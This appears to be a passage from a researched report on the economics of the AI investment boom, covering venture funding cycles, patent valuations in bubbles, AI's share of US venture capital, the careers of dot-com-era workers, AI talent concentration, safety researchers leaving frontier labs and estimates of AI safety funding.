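If this theory is right, startups that get their first money in a boom should fail more often. But they would also fail more often if investors had simply become careless. The size of the successes helps distinguish the two explanations, because successes should be bigger only if investors were taking bigger risks.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested this on 12,285 American startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. They followed the startups until the end of 2010 and compared those funded in the busier half of the 80 quarters with those funded in the quieter half. The last three rows of the table cover only companies that reached an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public.

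| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups with first funding, per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that reached an IPO | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The pattern held after controlling for industry, location, the startup's age and the amount it raised. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile of activity) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised the chance of failure from 20% to 35%. Among companies that went public in the same year, the same move added $54 million to the value at IPO. Leaving out startups from the dot-com years of 1998 to 2000 cut the effect on failure by more than half but did not eliminate it.

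Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's deals in busy and quiet periods and found that the same investors changed what they funded. This suggests that booms don't produce more failures and bigger successes just because inexperienced investors rush in and back the failures while better investors back the successes. The most experienced investors had much bigger successes in busy periods. Less experienced investors had similar losses but no clear improvement in their successes.

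Risky new technology may also attract money, rather than money leading investors to choose riskier projects. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore looked for changes in venture funding that were unrelated to startups' ideas. They used the sums raised five to eight quarters earlier by leveraged buyout funds, which borrow to buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often set one budget for buyout and venture funds together, so a larger budget brings more money to startups even if their ideas are no better. The effects were larger when measured this way, which suggests that money itself changes which projects investors choose. The method fails if buyout fundraising is connected to the riskiness of new technology two years later, for instance because cheap credit encourages both.

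The study is good evidence that hot markets widen the range of outcomes, but it doesn't settle whether they improve the average. In the raw figures, each startup from an active quarter produced an average of $37.6 million of IPO value (10% of $376 million), compared with $26 million in quieter quarters. Adding only the $54 million difference from the controlled comparison to the quieter quarters' $200 million lowers the active-quarter average to $25.4 million (10% of $254 million), slightly below the $26 million for quieter quarters. This calculation is rough and leaves out acquisitions.

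### What investors pay for innovation in a bubble

Higher values at IPO are also an imperfect measure of success, because share prices may be too high. In 1686 William Phips raised money to search for sunken Spanish ships and came back with 34 tons of treasure. Between 1691 and 1693, inventors registered 17 patents for recovering treasure, and many new companies sold shares, but their expeditions found only a few cannons. *How Speculation Affects the Market and Outcome-Based Values of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) uses this episode to introduce research on how bubbles affect the price of an invention.

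*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) covers more than a million patents. It measures how much a company's share price rises relative to the market in the three days after the company receives a patent. It compares ordinary years with bubbles, which it defines by the same kind of steep price rise that Greenwood, Shleifer and You examined in *Bubbles for Fama*. The definition does not depend on a later crash, so it includes some booms that were probably justified. That should make any difference between bubbles and ordinary years harder to find.

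In bubbles, the market value of a patent was about 30% higher than usual, and the combined value of a company's patents in a year was 40% to 50% higher. But profits over the next five years were no better than after similar patents at other times. Patents that other inventors cited more often still brought higher profits, and investors paid an even larger premium for them in bubbles. So investors could recognise better inventions but paid too much for them.

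Investors also misprice an innovator's competitors. A company's shares normally fall when its rivals innovate, because it will probably lose customers. In bubbles this drop mostly disappeared, even though rivals' innovations hurt the company's sales as much as ever.

Haddad and colleagues attribute both results to disagreement about which company will win. Suppose four labs compete for a market worth $100 billion that only one of them can capture. Each lab has its own group of investors who give it a 70% chance of winning and each of the others 10%. If each group sets the price of the lab it favours, each lab is valued at $70 billion and the four together at $280 billion. This can happen even though everyone agrees that the market is worth $100 billion and nobody is wrong about the technology. Investors can therefore fund all four labs on terms that make sense for only one.

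The number of new patents in a technology class also rises by about 15% during bubbles. Together with the evidence on startups, this suggests that booms fund more innovation, and more unusual innovation, but at prices that later profits don't justify. Some of the money raises startups' valuations without paying for extra work. Research on more than 4,000 ventures, reported by Janeway and colleagues, found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised valuations by 7% to 20%.

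### Money that follows labels

Investors who want to invest in a new technology need a quick way to identify the companies working on it, and a name can be enough. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that adopted internet-related "dotcom" names. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than expected. The gain was similar regardless of how much business the company did on the internet, and it did not reverse during the study period.

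After the crash, companies that removed "dotcom" from their names gained about 64% over sixty days, according to a follow-up that Rau describes in *Name Changes*. Companies choose when to change their names and may announce other plans too, so the name may not explain the whole gain. But because companies gained both after adding the word and after removing it, it is hard to argue that the word carried useful information about the business.

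Labels can redirect new money as well as raise share prices. Rau and two colleagues found that investment funds tended to rename themselves after styles that had recently earned high returns. The renamed funds attracted about 30% more money than expected over the following year, but their performance did not improve.

With AI, some companies have gone further and made false claims. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had misled clients about their use of AI. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that Nate had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed its customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing so by hand. These cases show that some people value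 the AI label enough to risk prosecution, but there are too few of them to show how common such claims are.

### AI's share of venture capital

The quarterly *Venture Monitor* (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026), published by a data company and the trade association for American venture capital, gives yearly totals for all US venture deals and for AI deals. The difference is the amount that went to companies outside AI.

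| Billions of dollars | All deals | AI | AI's share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 156.3 | 38.3 | 25% | 118.0 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 34% | 237.4 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% | 95.6 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% | 99.4 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% | 110.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% | 56.8 |

By the end of September 2026, AI's share of venture funding for the year had slipped to 82.7% of $515.8 billion, according to Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026). The worldwide share is lower, at almost two thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

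The label "AI" inflates these figures to some extent. PitchBook and the NVCA classify the payments company Stripe, the corporate-card provider Ramp and the betting market Polymarket as AI companies. As more businesses add AI to their products and descriptions, money can move from the last column to the AI column even if the same companies receive it.

Most of the money goes to very few companies. About eight deals, or 0.05% of all American venture deals in 2025, made up half of that year's deal value (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026, year-end edition). In the first quarter of 2026, five companies received $195.6 billion (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026, first-quarter edition), which is nearly half of the total for the first six months. But headline figures can overstate how much of the money is new. Investors had committed $15 billion of the $65 billion in Anthropic's second-quarter round before the round took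 place.

Deals under $100 million fell from 43.8% of total funding in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026, but the amount invested in them stayed at roughly the same annual rate. It was about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025, and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. About 5,700 companies raised their first venture round in that half, and the full-year number is on course for a record.

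### What other fields lost

Whether the AI boom appears to have taken money from other fields depends on the year used for comparison. Startups outside AI received 54% less money in 2025 than in 2021, but investment was high in nearly every field in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero. Their 2025 funding was 7% lower than in 2019, before adjusting for inflation, and 15% higher than in 2023.

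The timing is also evidence against a simple transfer of money from other fields to AI. Nearly all of the fall in other fields' funding came between 2021 and 2023, when AI funding also fell, by $51 billion. The recovery is more open to criticism, because other fields largely missed it. Total funding grew by $153 billion between 2023 and 2025, and about nine tenths of the increase went to AI.

It is harder to tell how much of that increase they would have received without AI. A pension fund that wants to own startups might have put its money into biotechnology instead, but a chipmaker that invests in its own customers would not. Rhodes-Kropf, one of the two economists behind the theory of financing risk, says in Mayor's *Radical innovation needs a 'hot market.' So now what?* that in hot times everything that would normally get funding still does, and more radical projects get money as well.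 The figures since 2023 are roughly consistent with this for American startups as a whole, though particular fields could still have lost funding.

There are signs of such losses. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of deals for the youngest cybersecurity companies fell for the second quarter in a row, even though the wider market was strong. More than a third of the remaining deals went to companies working on AI security (Zorz, 2026). In 2025, technology companies found it easy to sell shares to the public, while biotechnology companies did not (PitchBook-NVCA, 2025). Weak results in biotechnology could also explain that difference, so it is not clear evidence that technology crowded out biotechnology.

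Startups outside AI also face more financing risk. Among companies that raised their first round in 2025, 12.1% of those in AI had raised a second by the end of June 2026, compared with 6.9% of the rest. AI companies also get better terms. At the Series A stage, usually the first large round, the median AI company was valued at $83 million before the new investment, and the median company outside AI at $44 million. Some of the gap may reflect faster growth among AI companies. But an investor who sees these numbers has a reason to avoid a good project outside AI, because other investors may not fund it later.

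The favoured companies face a different risk, because they will have to justify their valuations when they next raise money. Shares in startups that last raised money in 2021 now sell at a 59.1% discount, according to Dina (2026) in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*.

### Has money narrowed AI research?

A more specific complaint is that the boom has narrowed AI research to a single approach, scaling large models with more data and computing power. The money is certainly concentrated in companies that follow this approach. By mid-2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Together, they account for about 28% of the venture capital American AI companies have raised since 2016.

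The record number of new startups is weaker evidence of variety than it seems. Most founders can now build on an existing model instead of training their own, so hundreds of companies may depend on the same few models and the same underlying method. Nisha Dua, a partner at the venture firm BBG Ventures, complains in the same PitchBook-NVCA report that many funds invest in a "commodity middle" of similar AI products. Dua has an interest in saying this because BBG Ventures attracts investors by promising to be different.

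Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. Companies' research was less varied than universities' and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They wrote before the current boom, so speculation after 2022 cannot have started this trend, though it may have strengthened it.

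Janeway and colleagues describe one way plentiful money can reduce experimentation. A study they cite links the growth of very large late-stage rounds since 2014 to a decline in the number of startups with early-stage funding. When a few large funds hold most of the money, they tend to make bigger investments rather than more of them. Early investors then try to guess which startups the large funds will support, and back those. The conditions for this are present in AI. Five venture firms raised 73.1% of all new commitments in the first quarter of 2026. Yet the number of companies raising a first round is near a record, so at least by that count, early experimentation has not shrunk.

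Narrowing could still be harmful. Suppose a popular method has a 40% chance of solving a problem, and five alternatives each have an independent 20% chance. If five labs all use the popular method, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of a solution is 40%. If each lab tries a different alternative, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Ordinary competition would lead some of these labs to try different methods. The popular method has a 40% chance of working, but a fifth lab that joins it has to share the market with four others, so it can expect 8% of the market on average. If it tries an alternative alone, it has a 12% chance of succeeding where the popular method fails and taking the whole market. But Haddad and colleagues found that investors mostly ignore competitors during bubbles. An investor who is sure that their own lab will beat the other four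 sees a 40% chance of taking the whole market, and chooses the popular method.

This would be a misallocation, but nobody knows the true probabilities for AI. Scaling also attracted money because it produced better models, so the concentration of funding may reflect the evidence rather than hype. Labs also use their computing budgets to try new training methods as well as to build larger models. To show that money itself narrowed the research, researchers would need a change in funding unrelated to technical results, like the one Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's study drew from buyout funds. The evidence supports the more limited claim that a few companies now control most of the venture money in AI and so strongly influence which ideas anyone tests at scale.

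### When bubbles leave something useful

The main defence of bubbles is that investors can lose money while society gains. Carlota Perez's history of technology describes how speculation pays for networks such as canals and railways earlier and on a larger scale than careful investors would, and how the networks remain after the collapse. Janeway and colleagues add that booms support risky experiments. They cite evidence that venture-backed companies produce an unusually large share of the most influential patents, and that this share rises in booms and falls in downturns.

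New technologies can develop without a bubble, however. Janeway and colleagues also mention a comparison of 58 technologies over 150 years, only some of which led to speculative bubbles. The bubbles tended to need an uncertain commercial future, ordinary savers who could buy the shares, and a story that aligned those savers' beliefs. So the gains from a boom should be compared with what slower, more careful investment would have built. If investors lose $40 billion, the boom benefits society only if other people gain over $40 billion more than they would have otherwise.

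The defence is strongest when the assets last, as railway lines did. But in the previous section's data-centre example, short-lived chips make up 60% of the cost. If AI companies had to wait a decade for enough demand, as some owners of optical fibre did, most of what they had bought would be obsolete.

Infrastructure can also have a lasting effect by making experiments cheaper. Research cited by Janeway and colleagues found that when cloud computing let startups rent computers in small amounts instead of buying them, from 2006, more ideas became worth trying and investors funded more young companies. In the earlier example of financing risk, project A was not worth starting when later funding was available half the time. If its first stage cost $5 million instead of $10 million, A would be worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 160 − 5 = $3 million, and investors would fund it even in a cold market. AI coding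 tools may already be having this effect, since PitchBook-NVCA credit them with lowering the cost of building technology companies.

A failed experiment is useful to society only if other people can learn from it. Published papers, openly available models and employees who move to new jobs all spread the lessons. A lab that keeps its results secret and then closes may pass on very little.

Who bears the losses also matters. Shareholders who lose their savings in a bubble have at least chosen the risk, but loans can spread the damage to banks and to companies that have nothing to do with AI. Perez distinguishes bubbles in technology from bubbles in credit. The AI boom began as the first kind and increasingly relies on borrowing. Anyone who defends bubbles by counting benefits to people who never invested must also count harm to them. An unneeded canal mostly hurt its owners, whereas an AI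 system that a company releases without enough testing could hurt many other people.

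## How does a boom change where skilled people work?

An AI company that raises a large round can spend it on computing or people. Suppliers can make more chips, but an experienced researcher takes years to train, so in the short run a company mostly gets researchers by hiring them away from other employers or persuading graduates to choose AI over other fields. A boom can therefore change where skilled people work much faster than it changes how many there are. Whether the shift is a misallocation depends on what these people would have done otherwise and how useful their new experience proves.

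### The dot-com generation in France

The best evidence on the value of that experience comes from the late 1990s. *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026) studies skilled workers who joined the information and communication technology (ICT) sector during the dot-com boom, when easy financing let new companies pay high wages. An earlier version, *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (2019), has the detailed figures.

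The study uses records from 1994 to 2015 in which French employers had to report what they paid each employee. For a sample of one worker in 24, the records follow the worker from job to job. The study counts managers, professionals and heads of companies with at least ten employees as skilled, and together they make up 16% of the workforce.

Before the boom, about 17% of skilled people entering the labour market started in ICT. The share rose to 31% at the peak and fell back to 19% afterwards. People already established in other careers hardly moved, so the boom changed where skilled people worked almost entirely through their first jobs.

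Skilled workers who started in ICT between 1998 and 2001 at first earned about 5% more than similar workers who started elsewhere. This premium disappeared after the crash, and by 2015 they earned about 6% less. Discounted at 5% a year, their total earnings over the whole period were 4.3% lower, a loss of about €18,400 in 2000 prices.

Pay grew more slowly at every level, whereas among entrepreneurs an average loss often hides a few spectacular successes. The shortfall in growth was 10.5% at the 10th percentile and 12.1% at the 75th. It was about as large for people who started at fast-growing companies or at the French subsidiaries of American companies.

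### Weak recruits, a weak sector or outdated skills?

The boom may have attracted less able people, whose weaknesses became visible only when demand cooled. Or the whole sector may have paid badly after the crash. Hombert and Matray separate these explanations with a model in which the pay gap between ICT and other sectors has three parts:

pay gap = skills gained or lost since entry + ability at entry + current demand for the sector's workers

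Everyone in the sector faces the same demand in a given year, but people who entered at different times can differ in ability and accumulated skills. Comparing three groups of entrants therefore helps identify the cause.

| First job | ICT pay gap at the start | ICT pay gap in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–96, before the boom | About zero | −6.2% |
| 1998–2001, during the boom | +4.6% | −6.2% |
| 2003–05, after the crash | −2.2% | About zero |

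The first group chose ICT before the boom, so the boom can't have lowered their average ability. They earned a premium of 6.7% at its peak and then fell just as far behind as the people who joined later. The third group caught up, though it should have fallen behind too if low demand after the crash were the cause. The remaining explanation is that skills acquired during the boom lost their value.

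The pattern across jobs also fits this explanation. Only people in science, technology and engineering jobs fell behind, while managers who started in ICT did about as well as managers elsewhere. The loss was larger at companies with more technical staff. Nearly all of the relative decline happened while people stayed with the same employer, so layoffs after the crash explain very little of it. Having many colleagues of the same age does not seem to have blocked promotions either.

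The inference is still indirect because the records show pay, not skills. Hombert and Matray do not claim that the bubble made skills go out of date. Rapid technical change could have both attracted the investment and made the skills outdated. The data also leave out people who moved abroad and individual stock options. Hombert and Matray tried dividing each company's profits among its skilled staff, which hardly changed the result, but this misses the gains of an engineer who sold options at the peak or left for California.

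### Where the finance went

The 2026 version adds the finding that, during the boom, investors disproportionately financed the companies whose workers later had the largest declines in productivity. Hombert and Matray conclude that this worsened the loss of skills across the economy. Hombert also describes the long-run pay discount as "concentrated in firms that received high capital flow".

This evidence comes close to directly linking speculative money to misallocated talent, but it does not prove that investors chose badly. Companies working with the newest technology probably needed the most capital, and their employees' skills were also the most likely to become outdated. A careful investor with no interest in resale prices might have funded many of the same companies.

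The loss also looks smaller for the country than for the workers themselves. If pay reflects productivity, and the boom drew an extra 14% of skilled entrants into ICT, their 6.2% lower pay reduced the pay of all skilled entrants in 2015 by about 0.9%. Even this may overstate the harm, because some of what these workers built benefited customers and later companies. *Beware of tech bubbles* (Hombert and Matray, 2020) allows that the boom may have raised productivity overall, though the people who contributed to the increase did not benefit.

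Evidence from Sweden is more encouraging for workers. Liu (2024), in *How IT Specialized Majors Pay Off*, followed people with IT degrees, including those who took jobs outside IT. About 60% of those who graduated in 2000 found work in the IT sector, compared with about 20% of those who graduated in 2003. Relative to graduates in other fields, bust graduates initially earned about 24% less than boom graduates. After ten years the difference was about 6%, and much of the recovery came from well-paid jobs outside IT. Older IT workers mostly stayed in the sector and moved to lower-paying companies.

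Liu's two figures compare the bust's graduates with the boom's, so they do not show whether the boom's graduates later fell behind people in other fields, as the French entrants did. Liu's results and the French ones are compatible if a technical education keeps its value better than experience with one generation of technology. In that case, a crash does less harm to the people it displaces when they are young enough to learn something else.

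### Does this apply to AI researchers?

AI skills could go out of date even faster than web skills did, especially since the labs are trying to automate AI research. But the best-known researchers have much more bargaining power than a French graduate had in 1999. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) mentions seven-figure salaries for top researchers. It also reports that pay tripled or quadrupled for people hired away from EleutherAI, a small nonprofit lab, by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

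With a raise like that, the French result is little help in predicting whether the researcher will regret the move. Someone whose pay triples for two years gains four years of their old salary. If they then earned 6% less than they otherwise would have, it would take 67 years to cancel the gain, ignoring interest. Pay in shares makes the gain less certain, since a crash can wipe out much of their value before an employee can sell.

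A graduate who joins an ordinary AI start-up for slightly more than another employer would pay is much closer to the French case. The French result also matters to anyone planning to rehire these people after a crash, because what they learned at a lab may be worth less by then. When star researchers move, the larger loss is probably the work they leave behind, which the pay data cannot measure.

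### A growing share of hires at a few companies

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mapped AI workers' moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. The study identified AI jobs by keywords in their titles and descriptions. The "core" in the table is the top tenth of companies by PageRank, which ranks a company higher if it hires from other highly ranked companies.

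| | AI jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Hires going to the top tenth of companies, 2010 | 55.8% | About 83% |
| Hires going to the top tenth of companies, 2022 | 73.0% | About 83% |
| US core companies still in the core a year later | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Other US companies that entered the core within a year | 3.6% | 1.1% |

AI hiring became much more concentrated, though in 2022 it was still less concentrated than hiring for other jobs. In the United States, a company with ten times as many past AI hires as a rival could expect to make about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about 9 times as many in other kinds of work. Yet the leading companies changed more often in AI than in other kinds of work.

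Part of the increase in concentration may come from the growth of the field. When there are few AI workers, most companies that hire any hire only one or two, so even the largest recruiters have a modest share. Differences between companies become easier to see as the number of job moves grows, so the concentration measured in 2010 may be too low.

The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT launched, so they cannot show how the current boom has affected hiring. They show that AI talent was already moving towards a small group of companies before the investment of 2023 to 2026. The boom is therefore less likely to have caused this concentration, though new money might reinforce it. Li and colleagues also found that companies more central in these networks had a higher market value the following year, even when their AI workforces were the same size. If investors reward companies for attracting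 talent from the right places, managers have a reason to poach employees in addition to the work those employees would do.

The method leaves out some of the moves that matter most for misallocation. It counts only moves out of AI jobs, so it misses physicists and biologists who switch to AI. It also leaves out moves between regions, such as when a researcher leaves a European company for an American one.

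### Competing with the labs for staff

Employers outside the labs have always had to attract people with something other than pay. When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, it offered jobs to ten leading researchers for a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, still relies on its staff's commitment to the work. Ted Schmitt, a senior director there, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its engineers could almost certainly earn more at a large technology company, and that caring about the work "only goes so far".

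Access to computing also draws people to the labs. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, recalls when researchers trained the models for celebrated papers on a laptop at a conference. OpenAI spent $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million on a later model. EleutherAI's budget was under $3 million a year, so a researcher there couldn't train a model of that size, whatever the salary. Universities have the same problem. They produced most new AI models a decade ago, but companies now produce the vast majority.

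That shift is weaker evidence that academics are leaving universities than it may seem, because a professor can stay and stop training large models. Some of the change may also be a sensible division of labour, since a nonprofit adds little by building another large model if companies are going to build them anyway. EleutherAI now studies how models reach decisions and maintains widely used training data, while Ai2 builds tools for tasks such as detecting illegal fishing. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes other nonprofits and foundations that have also moved to work that companies neglect.

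The argument is weaker for work that needs independence. Biderman wants some experts in AI development to have no financial interest in its commercial success. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes that test AI models need people who understand the models well, and labs are most willing to pay for those same people. If an institution matched an offer of three times the salary, a fixed grant would support only a third as many staff. Government institutes also usually have public pay scales, which leave them less room to match outside offers.

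Biderman's case also shows that investors can try to change an institution without hiring anyone away from it. A prominent venture capitalist offered EleutherAI $100 million, more than 30 times its annual budget, to give up its nonprofit status, and it refused. Jerry Kaplan, a former Stanford researcher who has followed AI since the 1970s, says that a rush of investment "distorts the field, usually for a few years". He bases this on earlier cycles, which raised far less money than the present one already has.

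### Safety researchers inside the labs

Many safety researchers work for the companies whose systems worry them. These companies have the most capable models, the computing power to study them and the authority to change them before release. At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Foundations have no real equivalent of that job, because only the company that trains a model can decide how it should behave.

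Critics reply that a lab's main product is more capable AI, no matter what an individual employee works on. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that people who plan to join a lab and do only safety work misunderstand its priorities and incentives. In this view, safety work also helps the lab sell its next model.

Several departures from Anthropic in August and September 2026 brought this dispute to public attention. Jacob Coxon, who had moved there from OpenAI, decided to leave the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in the race to build AI that can improve itself, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and not on safety. Earlier resignations had come with similar warnings, but this time important staff who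 stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

Around the same time, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Benton argues that competition leads every lab to spend too little on safety, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. If Benton is right, outside evaluators need people who know how labs work, and a resignation can bring them that knowledge, which is scarcer outside the labs.

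Benton also writes that many former colleagues are terrified of the systems they help build but stay because they believe less conscientious people would replace them. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, thinks this reasoning has changed the company. If employees believe that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable.

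These accounts come from people who chose to leave, and Zarkesh says few do. They are good evidence of why some employees object, but they can't show what most safety researchers think or whether the labs are losing more of them than they hire. All three left in the three months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so the approaching sale did not stop them from leaving, though it may have stopped others.

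In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, made the most prominent call for others to also leave frontier AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public, but he rejects the claim that each company must win because its rivals would be worse.

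Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He therefore has an interest in whether researchers leave the labs. But he says the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, which weakens one argument for staying, that only the labs can pay for serious technical work.

Much of the disagreement is about who would fill the vacant job. Suppose a researcher does safety work worth 10 units a year at a lab and could do work worth 5 units at an independent organisation that has no other suitable candidate. If the lab's next choice would do work worth 8 units, leaving loses 2 units at the lab and adds 5 at the organisation. If the next choice would do work worth only 3, leaving loses 7 and adds 5, so the researcher should stay. In both cases, any help the safety work gives to a dangerous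 race would count against staying.

High pay during a boom brings the labs more applicants, which makes many of their employees easier to replace, and it leaves independent organisations with more jobs they can't fill. For a typical safety researcher, the boom therefore probably strengthens the case for working outside a lab, but it also increases the pay they would give up by doing so. The case for staying at a lab remains strongest for the few people whose influence over a model's training or release would not pass to their successor.

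## How much money, talent and computing power goes to AI safety?

Nobody keeps complete accounts of spending on AI safety. Foundations publish many of their grants, but companies rarely report what their safety teams cost. Most estimates therefore start with philanthropy and leave out a large part of the field.

### What philanthropists give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a platform where donors choose projects to support. The figures below come from the November edition and are in millions of dollars.

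| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
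| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The totals are about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both count some money twice because funders give to one another. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Manifund thinks these overlaps are too small to change the overall picture.

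The largest row, for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a bigger problem because its figures aren't limited to AI. Coefficient gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its $409 million for 2025 combines $324 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If a third of it goes to risks other than AI, the total for 2026 falls to about $1.5 billion. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some AI grants, such as $160 million for an organisation called Resolution.

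AI safety funding from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is also hard to count, and Manifund's figure of $250 million is an estimate. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation account for about two thirds of the increase between 2025 and 2026, so the growth is less certain than it appears from the totals.

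*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition and gets a much smaller figure, $0.22 billion for "strict AI safety" in 2025, but does not break it down. Leaving out Coefficient's $85 million for general catastrophic risks would still leave Manifund's total at $481 million. The rest of the gap probably comes from activities that support safety research or border on it, since Manifund's funders also pay for career advice, events, media, policy work and research on the welfare of AI systems. An estimate of the money spent on making models safe might exclude all of these, but an estimate of society's whole effort to prevent harm from AI would include most of them.

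### Compared with what?

People often compare spending on AI safety with total spending on AI, and the result depends mostly on what they count as AI spending.

| Spending on AI | Amount | Per $1 of safety giving (Manifund) | Per $1 of safety giving (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | About $12 billion | $22 | $56 |
| Private investment in American AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $505 | $1,300 |
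| AI capex, 2026 scenario | $765 billion | $413 | No figure |
| AI investment worldwide, 2026 forecast | $1 trillion | $540 | No figure |

The first row is the closest measure of capabilities work, but it relies on some guesswork. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly half of that went to research. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. The row leaves out salaries and every other lab, so the full ratio would be higher.

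Capital expenditure is a much looser comparison, because frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power and use part of that to serve customers. Private investment has a similar problem, since it includes unspent money and funding for companies that only build applications.

None of these comparisons supports the popular claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. At that ratio, capabilities spending in 2025 would have been $2.2 trillion by the strict count of safety funding, or $5.7 trillion by Manifund's. Dividing the worldwide forecast for 2026 by the strict figure for 2025 mixes two years and still gives only about 4,500 to 1. With $1 trillion of AI investment, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would leave $100 million for safety, less than Coefficient's single grant to Resolution.

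### What the labs spend

Labs also pay for safety work themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

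That percentage may understate the effort put into safety. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), so a team could employ many researchers and use few chips. The estimate also covers a single week and relies on Anthropic's best-effort labels for its own work.

Even so, safety computing at one lab may cost more than all the grants Manifund counted for 2025. Anthropic's stock market filing, which Gan uses, shows that it spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If half to three quarters of this went to research and development, safety's 6% share of that was about $170 million to $250 million for the quarter, or $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year.

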